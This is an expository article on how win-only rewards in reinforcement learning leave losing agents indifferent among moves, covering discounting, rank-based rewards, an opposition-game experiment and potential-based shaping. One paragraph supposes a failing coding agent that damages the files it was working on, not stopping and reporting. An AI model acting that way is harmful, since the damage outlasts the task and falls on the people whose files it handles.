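# Win-Only Rewards and How Agents Play When They Are Losing

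## How a win-only reward treats losing play

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a board game, a video game or a coding exercise, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Designers often use a win-only reward, a single reward at the end that depends only on whether the agent won, drew or lost. Outside games, the equivalent reward depends only on whether the agent solved the task.

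A win-only reward gives all losses the same value, lower than that of any win. An agent that will lose whatever it does therefore earns no more reward for defending longer, losing narrowly or setting a last trap. Whether this matters depends on who the opponent is and on what the designers wanted besides wins.

### Episodes, values and search

An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a game. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, and the value of a position is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. *On Monte Carlo Tree Search and Reinforcement Learning* (Vodopivec, Samothrakis and Šter, 2017) sets out these definitions for game-playing programs. With a win-only reward, the return has at most one nonzero term. If a win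 counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the value of a position is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. An agent prefers one move to another only in the sense that the move has the higher expected return. Two moves with the same expected return are tied, and the agent is indifferent between them.

Many programs that learn board games this way use self-play, training on games against themselves or their earlier versions. They commonly choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows the tree built so far, adds a new position, and either estimates the result from there or plays the game out. The search then passes that result back up the tree, updating the average result of each move along the path. The estimate can come from a value network, a neural network that estimates the expected result from a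 position.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone by combining self-play, tree search and a value estimate. AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a number v, its estimate of the final outcome. When a game ends, the rules give the true outcome z, which is −1, 0 or +1, and training adjusts the network to shrink the squared error (z − v)². For the losing side, every position in the game therefore has a target of −1, whether the game lasted 30 moves or 300 and, in Go, whether the loss was by half a point or fifty.

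### Three losing moves

Suppose that the agent must choose among three moves, all of which lose against a perfect opponent.

- Move A loses at once.
- Move B loses after 40 more moves, 20 by each side, and nothing that either side plays in between can change the result.
- Move C loses at once if the opponent finds the single correct answer. After any other answer the agent wins at once.

Against a perfect opponent all three moves are worth −1, and the agent is indifferent among them. Now let the opponent miss the correct answer to C with probability ε. Moves A and B are still worth −1, while C is worth

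(1 − ε) × (−1) + ε × (+1) = −1 + 2ε.

If the opponent misses the answer 10% of the time, C is worth −0.8, and an agent with accurate estimates will play it. At a miss rate of 0.1%, C is worth −0.998. The agent should still choose C, but the gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.002, and a learning agent has only estimates from a finite number of noisy results. If it judged C by averaging finished games, it would need about 36 of them before a gap of 0.2 reached twice the standard error, and about 4,000 for a gap of 0.002. A stronger training opponent therefore brings the agent closer to indifference, even when one move is still better.

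Self-play pushes ε toward zero because the opponent improves at the same rate as the agent, but ε doesn't reach zero. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, by Kong, Ram and Yu, tested AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp, two games where researchers can check each move against an exact solution, and found strong but imperfect play. Self-play training also deliberately adds randomness to the choice of moves so that the agent explores. The imperfect play and the added randomness both keep ε above zero during training, and nobody sets how far above with lost positions in mind.

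Game theorists met the same difficulty in programs that compute strategies exactly. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) describes a game in which a player can either end play immediately for a payoff of 0 or pass the move to an opponent. The opponent can then keep the player's payoff at 0 or blunder and let the player get 1. Both of the player's choices guarantee 0, so a method that compares only guaranteed values may recommend ending the game, even though passing risks nothing and might gain 1. The paper's remedy uses an older concept, the proper equilibrium, in which each player assumes that the other makes every possible mistake with some vanishingly small probability, and makes mistakes that lose more much less often than mistakes that lose less.

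Under that assumption, move C ranks above the other two losing moves, A and B, for any ε greater than zero. Moves A and B stay tied because neither gives the opponent a chance to make a mistake. To separate them, a designer needs a tie-breaker, a second aim such as score or game length that ranks outcomes with the same result.

Move B is stricter than most long defences, because in a real game each of the opponent's 20 moves might carry some chance of throwing the win away. If that chance were 0.1% per move, and a single slip handed the agent the game, the opponent would slip at least once in about 2% of games and B would be worth about −0.96. That is better than C against an opponent with the same error rate, since C offers one chance of an error and the long defence offers 20. Resistance, meaning how long and how hard a losing player makes the opponent work for the win, can therefore have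 value under a win-only reward, but only through the opponent's errors.

### Ties, missing signals and gambles

A poor-looking move from a losing agent can have at least three causes, which are easy to confuse because they produce similar games.

In a tie in preference, the case just described, the alternatives are equal in expected result, or so nearly equal that the agent's estimates cannot separate them, and something other than the reward decides the move. In AlphaZero, as Silver and colleagues describe it, each simulation favours moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. When all the values equal −1, the value term no longer distinguishes the moves, and the choice depends on the network's existing probabilities and the visit counts. Training then teaches the network to imitate the search, so whatever habit the network already had can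 persist with no pressure for or against it. *SAI* (2019), a paper on a Go program of that name, similarly notes that the family of programs that began with AlphaGo play less than optimally when the estimated win rate is very high or very low, because the win rate then no longer separates good moves from inferior ones.

In *Solved Games*, a GitHub discussion thread, a user gave an anecdotal account of training AlphaZero-style agents on tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. When the agent moved second, it gave every move about the same probability, so it played almost at random and failed to block obvious threats, even after the human had played weakly. The user guessed that the agent assumed an optimal opponent and counted the game as lost. That could explain the unblocked threats if the position was lost anyway, but not why the agent sometimes missed a winning move.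 Any win-only reward is higher for a winning move than for a losing one, so the agent's estimates in those positions were probably wrong, perhaps because self-play had seldom reached them.

A missing learning signal is a different problem. A much better line of play may exist, but the agent has never found it, and every episode so far has ended in the same failure. Many training methods reinforce or discourage an attempt according to its advantage, which is how much better it scored than the average of the attempts it is compared with. If every attempt scores −1, the average is also −1 and every advantage is zero, so the agent can't learn from the results how to change. The same happens when a language model answers a question many times and is wrong every time. All the options appear to be worth −1, as they do in a true tie, but the agent is losing because of how it currently plays, whereas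 in a true tie no policy would do better.

Where the signal is missing, designers can leave the reward as it is and supply easier opponents, simpler tasks or better exploration. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues did this in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* when they trained AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy video game StarCraft II. For struggling agents, they weighted the choice of each opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent. The weight is highest for an even match and zero for opponents the agent always or never beats. Such matchmaking would not help with a true tie, because the reward would still be the same for two losses.

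Under a win-only reward, a losing agent seeks risk while it can still win. In robot soccer, a team that is behind near the end should play aggressively, accepting a lower expected score for a higher probability of winning or at least drawing (McMillen, 2007). *Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) gives a method for computing the best policy for such problems and shows that this policy generally depends on the time remaining and the score so far. When only the result counts, attacking with all its players in the last minutes is the team's best choice, because losing by one more goal is no worse. The team will often concede that goal, and a spectator who judges by goal difference may call the play reckless. The agent still values its options differently and chooses the one with the highest value.

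Raising ε from 0 to 0.1 turns Move C from one of three tied losses into a sound gamble with a 10% chance of winning, so an agent that plays it is then maximizing its expected reward. To tell why an agent chose such a move, an observer needs to know both the agent's estimates of the alternatives' values and their actual values. The record of a lost game seldom contains either.

### Discounting and the number assigned to a loss

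The rewards discussed so far count the same whenever they arrive. Many reinforcement learning methods instead discount a reward, multiplying it by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Vodopivec and colleagues note that discounting in practice favours the shortest path to a solution, and that designers of game programs usually leave it out because the number of moves needed to win is irrelevant in most games. Vinyals and colleagues left it out of AlphaStar's win-loss reward for a similar reason, so that the reward would accurately reflect the true goal of winning.

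How discounting affects a losing agent depends on the number assigned to a loss. Without discounting, that number hardly matters. A designer can replace −1, 0 and +1 with 0, ½ and 1, and every comparison between moves comes out the same. With discounting, the two scales can rank moves differently. If a loss counts as 0, quick wins are worth more than slow ones, but a loss is worth 0 whenever it happens, because discounting zero still gives zero.

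If a loss counts as −1, discounting shrinks the penalty the longer the loss is delayed. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, for a loss after 10 steps and 0.366 for a loss after 100. The agent therefore has a reason to hold out, even though nothing rewards resistance directly. The user in *Solved Games* described a scoring function that returned 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and asked whether the code could value a late loss above an early one. No discount factor would have done this with that scoring, so another participant was right to suggest changing the scoring itself.

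Discounting adds a preference for delay, but it also changes other preferences. The three losing moves compare as follows against an opponent who misses the answer to C 10% of the time.

| Move | No discount, loss = −1 | γ = 0.99, loss = −1 | γ = 0.99, loss = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: loses at once | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B: loses after 40 more moves | −1 | −0.669 | 0 |
| C: loses unless the opponent errs | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.1 |

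In the middle column, the agent chooses B, giving up a 10% chance of winning for a defence that cannot succeed. It makes this choice unless the opponent's miss rate exceeds about 16.6%. A milder discount reduces the distortion. At γ = 0.9999, the agent switches to C once the miss rate passes about 0.2%. The discount factor determines how much chance of winning the agent will give up to delay a loss, so a designer who picks the factor for other reasons, such as stable learning, sets this trade-off unintentionally. Rewards added during the game can cause the same problem, except in potential-based shaping, where the added rewards cancel over an episode and leave ties unchanged.

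### When indifference is a fault

Against a perfect opponent, moves A, B and C all lose, so an agent that is indifferent between them gives up no reward. There is also a good reason to reward only the result, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Prolonging a hopeless game has no merit in itself, and human players resign such games as a courtesy. Anyone who calls the agent's play a fault therefore has to identify something of value that the reward doesn't measure.

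The harm is clearest against fallible opponents, because the agent wins fewer games. Suppose an agent trained against a near-perfect opponent has not learned to tell the three moves apart, so it picks one at random. Against people who miss the answer to C one time in ten, it will win about 3.3% of games, while an agent that always chose C would win 10%. The win-only reward would have reflected this difference if the agent had trained against similar opponents, so the problem is the mismatch between the opponents in training and those in use.

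A related problem arises when the agent is winning. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019) observe in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that AlphaZero-style agents often make slack moves once victory is assured, because a quicker or larger win earns nothing more, and that these moves occasionally give away enough of the advantage to change the result. The agent may rate two moves as equally good when they are not, and with no aim besides winning, it has no protection against that error.

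Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) point out that in games decided by the final score difference, AlphaZero may choose moves that give up points, because it treats all winning final positions as equivalent. The same argument applies to defeats, so a losing agent may give up fifty points when it could have given up two. This is harmless in a tournament that counts only wins, but it makes the losing side's moves nearly useless to a teacher who wants to see how a weaker side should defend, or to an analyst who wants the program's estimate of the score.

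Some failures also do more harm than others. A coding agent that cannot complete its task may stop and report the problem, or it may damage the files it was working on and then fail. If the reward depends only on whether the task was solved, both attempts score the same, and training does not teach the agent to prefer the harmless one. This is more serious than a lopsided score in Go, because the damage outlasts the episode and affects someone other than the agent's opponent. Simple fixes also work less well here, since a reward for holding out longer, which gives a chess player's opponent more chances to make a mistake, could give a failing coding agent more time to do damage.

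## A small chess-like game: measuring resistance in lost positions

Measuring resistance in a lost position requires a standard for the best possible defence, and an exact solution that records only who wins doesn't supply one. Kong and colleagues print the moves of a game of Chomp, in which two players take turns breaking pieces off a chocolate bar and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The exact solution lists all 12 of the winner's moves as best but no best move for any of the loser's 12 turns, because every move the loser could make loses. Schmidt and colleagues avoided this problem by using the length of the game as the standard, in a game simple enough for a program to play perfectly.

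### The opposition game

The opposition game uses two chess kings on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. Each king starts on its own back row, and the players take turns moving their king one square in any direction. A player wins by capturing the other king or by reaching the opponent's back row. If nobody has won after 180 ply (a ply is one move by one player), the game is a draw.

Each king can start on any of three squares, which gives nine starting positions. With perfect play, the first player wins from six of them and the second player from three. Ignoring the move count, the game has at most 1,404 positions (27 × 26 placements of the kings, with either side to move), so a computer can find the best move in every one.

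Game length distinguishes between moves that a win-only reward values equally. In one position the paper illustrates, Black has a move that wins in 11 ply and another that wins in 15, and all other moves lose.

### Four ways to reward the same game

Schmidt and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style agents by self-play with four rewards:

- The plain reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
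- The hand-tuned reward shrinks in proportion to the length of the game, from +1 for an instant win, or −1 for an instant loss, to 0 at 180 ply.
- The rank reward is 2f − 1, where f is the fraction of recent training games that had a worse outcome for the same side. Slow losses rank above quick ones, and quick wins above slow ones. The paper calls it a CDF reward, after the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of results below a certain level.
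- The fourth reward is the rank reward with a bonus for winning.

For the rank reward, the program kept the outcomes of the last 125 self-play games. In a smaller, invented example of 11 games, listed from worst to best, the first player lost five, in 12, 16, 20, 26 and 40 ply, and won six, in 45, 35, 27, 21, 17 and 15 ply. The loss in 12 ply ranks above none of the other ten games, so f = 0 and the reward is −1. The loss in 40 ply ranks above four of the ten, so f = 0.4 and the reward is −0.2. The slowest win earns 0 and the fastest +1. A losing player therefore gains 0.8 by lasting 40 ply instead of 12, without the designer having set a value for each ply.

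These rewards change during training. Once the agents stop losing in 12 ply, the 12-ply loss drops out of the set of recent games, a loss in 16 ply becomes the worst in the set, and its reward falls from −0.8 to −1. A network trained to predict the expected reward, as AlphaZero's is, would then have outdated estimates for positions that had not changed. The network in this experiment instead predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, the number of ply left if the game is won, and the number left if it is lost.

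The program uses the current ranks to convert those predictions into a value. Suppose that after 10 ply the network gives the first player a 60% chance of winning in 11 more ply, a 35% chance of losing in 16 more and a 5% chance of a draw. In the invented set, a win at ply 21 is worth 0.6, a loss at ply 26 is worth −0.4, and a draw is worth about −0.09 under the paper's formula. The value is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.35 × (−0.4) + 0.05 × (−0.09), or about 0.22. When the recent games change, the program only has to redo the conversion.

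The bonus comes from treating each game as half of an imaginary two-game match in which the players swap sides. A player who wins both games gets 1 point, and a player who wins one and is ahead only on game length gets α points (0.5 in the experiment). In the invented set, the bonus widens the gap between the slowest win and the slowest loss from 0.2 to 0.55.

The size of that gap matters when a losing player can gamble. Suppose the first player can accept a certain loss in 40 ply or try a move that either wins in 15 ply or loses in 12.

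| | Plain | Hand-tuned | Rank | Rank with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in 12 ply | −1 | −0.93 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Loss in 40 ply | −1 | −0.78 | −0.2 | −0.35 |
| Win in 45 ply | +1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Win in 15 ply | +1 | 0.92 | +1 | 0.7 |
| Chance of winning that justifies the gamble | any | above 8.4% | above 40% | above 27.6% |

With these game lengths, an agent trained on the rank reward would turn down a 39% chance of winning in order to lose slowly. Every win ranks above every loss, but the agent maximizes its average rank, so it will sometimes give up winning chances for a longer game. Discounting creates a similar trade-off, but with the rank reward the trade-off depends on which games are in the recent set.

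### Results against a perfect player

After each round of training, the agent played 18 games against a perfect player, two from each starting position. Schmidt and colleagues scored the games with the hand-tuned formula and reversed the sign of the total to count demerits. Losing all 18 games instantly would earn the agent 18 demerits. A perfect agent scores 0 because every starting position is a win for one side or the other, so the agent's nine wins cancel its nine losses.

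Agents trained on the plain reward never settled at 0, and the paper concludes that even at the end of training they did not resist optimally in lost positions. Agents trained on the hand-tuned reward learned optimal play quickly. The agent trained on the rank reward played randomly at first because it had no record of outcomes to compare, then improved quickly. The bonus sped up early learning, but the agent trained with it stalled for a time before reaching optimal play.

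The learning curves plateau near 5 demerits. There, an agent kept choosing moves that preserved a won position but did not finish the game before time ran out. The scoring formula gives 0.9 for a win in 18 ply and 0 for a timed-out game, so 5 demerits correspond to five or six of the nine winnable games timing out.

Each delaying move looks as good as a direct one if both still lead to a win. But enough delays lead to a draw, and even the plain reward is lower for a draw than for a win. Training can therefore correct the habit, and the agents with the plain reward slowly unlearned it. Training can't make the same correction in a lost position against a perfect player, because every move there leads to the same reward.

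The same delay appears in Hex, a larger game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) shows AlphaZero choosing a move that wins a turn later over one that wins immediately. AlphaZero valued every available move above 0.99, so its search had almost no basis for choosing between them.

The evidence on lost positions is weaker than the evidence on delayed wins, because the demerit total mixes the two. Losing four ply too early adds about 0.02 demerits, while letting one won game time out adds about 0.9. An agent that won its nine winnable games perfectly and lost each of the other nine 10 ply too early would have only 0.5 demerits. Slow wins also add demerits, so a total above 0 doesn't prove poor defence. Schmidt and colleagues infer weak resistance from the total and give no separate figure for the lost games. The inference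 is plausible under a win-only reward, but counting the ply in the nine lost games would have tested it directly.

The success of the hand-tuned reward is also unsurprising, because its agents trained on the formula that the experimenters later used to score them. The rank reward offers better evidence, because it only ranked quick wins above slow ones and slow losses above quick ones, yet its agent learned optimal play in a time comparable to AlphaZero's. However, the perfect opponent made this easier. It never makes the mistakes that a gamble relies on, so an agent that undervalued gambles in lost positions would not have scored worse in the test.

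### Ranking and game length in larger games

Schmidt and colleagues named more complex games as the next step. The Go programs KataGo and SAI reward larger wins by other means. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) used discounting to encourage faster wins in full chess but did not establish that discounting had a separate benefit. Most research that does use ranks or relative game length measures overall strength and provides little information about lost positions.

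Pepels, Tak and colleagues had already tried a bonus for quick wins and slow losses in *Quality-based Rewards for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Simulations* (2014). Their program compared the length of each simulated game with the average of recent simulations and adjusted the result accordingly. The bonus was capped at 0.25, so a simulated loss counted between −1.25 and −0.75, and even the slowest loss stayed well below the slowest win. Playing at one second per move against the same program without the bonus, it won 60.6% of games in Cannon, a chess-like game, and 55.7% in Amazons. It won 50.3% in Pentalath, a game of limited length, which is no clear gain.

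The same bonus improved a general game-playing program in 7 of 12 turn-based games and made it clearly worse in one, Quad, where it won only 44.7% of its games. Pepels and colleagues also tried ignoring the result and rewarding only the quality of the final position, measured for instance by the pieces left on the board. That version won just 23.7% of its games of Amazons and was significantly weaker in five of the six games tested. The length bonus helped partly because a long simulation full of poor moves is less reliable evidence about a position, whether the program is winning or losing.

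A stricter winning condition also makes the reward depend on game length. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021) describes a method for a version of Go on a 7 × 7 board in which White needs only one group of stones that Black can never capture. To make White win faster, the method counts a White win only if it comes within a certain number of moves, and adjusts that number so that each side wins about half the time. This should also give Black a reason to hold out in a position that is lost under the ordinary rules, because lasting past the limit counts as a success.

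Ranking can also recreate the ties it removed in the opposition game. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) used ranking to train an agent to pack boxes into the smallest possible container, a task with a graded score and no opponent. The program compared each score with the agent's 250 most recent ones and gave a reward of +1 above a chosen percentile and −1 below it. In training, this worked better than using the score directly. But it ties a near miss with a terrible packing, because both receive −1.

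This gets worse when problems vary in difficulty. Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* that even the best possible solution to an unusually hard problem may earn −1. They instead compare the agent with an earlier version of itself on the same problem. The opposition-game experiment also pooled easy and hard starting positions, but its rank reward is higher for a slow loss than for a quick one, whatever the starting position.

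*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) moves the ranking from the reward into the search. Ordinary tree search averages the results of each move. The paper's version stores the results and scores a move by how often a random one of its results beats a random result of another move, counting a tie as half. In the paper's example, move *a* has produced results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and move *b* results of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. Averaging favours *a*, by 0.4 to 0.3, but ranking favours *b*, which wins six of the nine possible comparisons.

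If the only possible results are a win and a loss, ordinal search ranks moves the same way averaging does, so it cannot break a tie between two certain losses. Breaking the tie requires a finer ordering of outcomes, which can make the method very cautious. For example, if slow losses rank above quick ones, ordinal search would choose a certain but slow defeat over a gamble that wins 10% of the time and otherwise loses at once, because the slow defeat is the better outcome in 90% of comparisons. It would prefer the gamble only if the chance of winning were above 50%.

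In a revised version, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) tested ordinal search on seven small video games, each with four limits on the amount of search. It ranked 1.6 on average among five programs, compared with 2.5 for ordinary tree search. Part of that lead came from higher scores in games that both programs nearly always won. Win rates were mixed even with the most search: ordinal search won 87.5% of its games of Chase and ordinary search won 80%, but in Boulderchase the figures were 62.5% and 75%. Each figure comes from 40 games at the best of 36 settings, so a gap of 12.5 points is five games. Both programs also used the game score to rank one loss above another, so the comparison doesn't show what adding a tie-breaker to a win-only reward would do.

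Updating the rank-based score also took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average, and *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) notes that time and memory use grow with the number of distinct outcomes. To limit this growth, the paper groups similar outcomes, which would bring back some ties if the outcomes were game lengths.

Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that pure ranking would accept a medical treatment that kills 49% of patients if it cured the rest. They therefore added a version that first compares options on the most serious distinction, here death or survival, and considers finer differences only among options that the first comparison cannot separate. In a simulation with 500 treatment decisions, this version caused about 2 to 5 deaths at its lower exploration settings. Averaging caused 42 to 80 deaths at the same settings, but produced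 somewhat higher average wellbeing. A game-playing agent built this way would compare winning chances first and the length of the defence second. The experiment covered only single, repeated choices, and the tree search that played the video games did not use this version.

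## Shaping theory: what keeps the ties and what breaks them

Three of the rewards in the opposition game gave the losing side more for lasting longer, and each would also have led an agent to pass up some chances to win. Potential-based shaping adds rewards during play without this side effect because the additions cancel over an episode, but for the same reason it does not break ties between losing lines. A designer who wants a losing agent to resist more needs another kind of bonus, and the agent may then give up some wins to get it.

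### How the added rewards cancel

Designers often add rewards for progress when a single reward at the end gives an agent too little to learn from. In the standard cautionary example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle circled to collect its progress bonus instead of reaching the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such failures to the form of the bonus and proposed a form that avoids them.

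Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough guess at how good the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In chess the potential could be the material balance, so that capturing a piece earns a reward and losing one costs the same amount.

Without discounting, an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N collects extra rewards of

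[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

When the discounted shaping rewards are added up over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence it because the starting state comes before its first action. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies stays the same, ties included, even if the potential is a poor guide to the task, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out.

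In the earlier example, move A loses at once and move B loses after 40 more moves. Suppose there is no discounting, the position before the choice has a potential of 0.3, and all final positions have a potential of 0. Move A takes the potential from 0.3 to 0 in one step, which adds −0.3 to the −1 for losing. After move B, the potential might first rise to 0.8, adding 0.5, but it has to fall back to 0 by the end, adding −0.8. Both moves return −1.3, so the agent is still indifferent between them.

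The result extends to games with several players. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged. These are the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus based on moves between states is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains. Other forms can still be safe in a particular game, but the designer has to know something about that game to show that they are.

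### The potential of a final position

The cancellation depends on the last term, the potential of the final position. If line B ends with a potential of 0.2, it returns −1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −1.1, and the agent prefers it to A. This breaks the tie, but it also changes the objective, because the reward now adds 0.2 for one kind of defeat. Move C wins if the opponent misses the only correct reply, which happens with probability ε. If C's final positions have a potential of 0, it returns −1.3 + 2ε on average, so the agent will choose B over C whenever ε is below 10%.

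Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent should choose the first, but the second has the higher shaped reward for any discount factor above 10/99 (about 0.1). In a game for two cooperating agents, a large potential on a bad final state creates a new equilibrium in which both agents move toward an outcome worth −10, although the original game had equilibria worth 10 and 9.

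Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even when a time limit cuts the episode short. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

Without discounting, final states can have any potential, not just zero, as long as they all share it. With discounting, a shared nonzero potential rewards or penalizes delay. If it is negative, its discounted size shrinks as the game goes on, like the −1 for a loss, so the agent gains by prolonging the game. A designer could create this incentive accidentally by using a material count that is negative for the losing side and forgetting to reset it when the game ends.

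### Why shaped agents can still play differently

The theorem ranks finished policies but doesn't describe how an agent learns one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) examines learning in Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state. The paper compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with each state's potential added to its estimates. Given the same experience, the two agents make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state.

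Shaping therefore works like an initial estimate, which can affect play in lost positions for a while. Suppose that two lost positions start with estimates of 0.4 and 0, that the only move in each loses, and that every visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward −1. The gap between the estimates shrinks from 0.4 to 0.14 after 10 visits to each position, and to 0.002 after 50. Until the gap closes, an agent choosing between the two positions prefers the one with the higher potential. If the potential reflects sound defensive principles, the agent may defend well in lost positions it has seldom visited. Further training removes the preference, because both moves are worth −1.

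The equivalence holds when value estimates are stored in a table, but Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks. A network shares its parameters among many positions, so changing the targets for one position can change the estimates for others. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) also calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how shaping affects neural-network agents that cross a 9 × 9 grid and see only a small area around them. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap blocks the way, and stepping into the lava ends the episode without a reward. A potential based on the shortest safe path sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance did not, and it more than doubled early deaths. With the straight-line potential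 and the larger of two fields of view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

The rule that keeps the ties contributed to these deaths. Both potentials are zero in final states and negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava raises the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, that step adds about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward adds about 0.12. The discounted additions over an episode sum to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but an agent early in training has not learned what follows each step. A board-game agent could face the same problem. If bad positions have negative potentials, the move that ends a lost game earns a positive addition, and a partly trained agent may learn to lose quickly.

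In an easier task, with a wall instead of lava and a smaller field of view, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned to reach the goal, while all 10 unshaped agents did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting. When Φ is negative, γΦ − Φ is slightly positive, so an agent receives a small reward for every step it stands still. They shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown. The experiment used two small tasks and one training set-up, so the failure rates may not apply to other agents.

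### The price of a bonus

Recent theory has looked for wider families of bonuses that preserve the optimal policies, and some of the resulting methods are designed to keep ties. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents a method that, as Bahrpeyma describes it, uses the agent's own value estimates to correct a bonus at each step. Actions tied for best under the original reward stay tied, and worse actions stay worse. Against a perfect opponent, every move in a lost position is tied for best, so the correction would cancel any bonus for holding out.

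A designer who wants the agent to resist can accept a weaker guarantee, that every policy that is optimal with the bonus was already optimal without it. The bonus may then rule out some of the tied policies, as long as it does not make a worse one optimal. The designer can also fade the bonus out during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* mentions an earlier method that shrinks the added rewards to zero by the end. The ties then return, but an agent that has learned to resist might keep doing so, since changing would not increase its reward.

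A bonus that stays in the reward has a price that a designer can calculate. Suppose that a win scores +1 and a loss −1, that there are no draws, and that the agent also receives e times a bonus, such as game length on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that wins with probability p then expects

2p − 1 + e × (expected bonus).

Lowering the probability of winning by d reduces the expected reward by 2d, and raising the expected bonus by g adds e × g. The agent therefore trades winning probability for bonus whenever e × g is greater than 2d. With e = 0.1 and g = 1, it will give up as much as 5 percentage points of winning probability. The score term in the Go program KataGo and the frequent small rewards in large video games involve the same kind of trade. With a rank-based reward, the rate of exchange depends on recent games.

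In a game without chance, this trade-off does not appear against a perfect opponent. Every move then leads to a certain win, draw or loss. With a draw scored at 0, these results differ by at least 1, so a bonus worth less than 1 in total can break ties but never makes a worse result preferable. Against fallible opponents, two moves can differ by a few percentage points of winning probability, and the agent starts to give up some of that probability for the bonus. A bonus that performs well against a perfect player may therefore lead to fewer wins against people.

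One way to limit the damage is to pay the bonus only for losses. If the agent's loss bonus is 0 and it can raise the bonus to 1 by giving up d of its winning probability, its expected reward changes from 2p − 1 to

2(p − d) − 1 + e(1 − p + d).

The trade pays when d is less than e(1 − p)/(2 − e). For e = 0.1, the limits are as follows.

| Chance of winning before the trade | Most it gives up if every game earns the bonus | Most it gives up if only losses earn it |
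|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 0 |
| 90% | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 2.6 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 4.7 points |
| 5% | 5 points | 5 points |

If only the loser receives the bonus, an agent that is certain to win no longer has any reason to risk the game for it. But the restriction makes almost no difference when the agent is far behind, which is where the designer wanted better play. An agent with a 5% chance of winning will still give up nearly all of that chance for a slow, certain defeat. The two players' rewards also no longer sum to zero, so a search that takes one player's value as the negative of the other's would need changing.

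### Putting the result first

A strict ordering, like the one Joppen and Fürnkranz used for medical treatments, avoids the exchange because the bonus counts only when the expected results are equal. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) illustrates it with progress through the game, where World 2-1 comes after World 1-4 even though its second number is lower.

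The strict ordering has to apply to the expected results themselves. It is not enough to rank every win above every loss, as the rank reward in the opposition game did.

A program can follow the rule directly in a small solved game, where it has exact values, but a learning agent has only estimates. Two losing moves that are both worth −1 might have estimates of −0.9993 and −0.9991, and the rule would then choose the second without using the bonus. Noisy estimates are almost never exactly equal, so the tie-breaker rarely applies and random error still determines the move.

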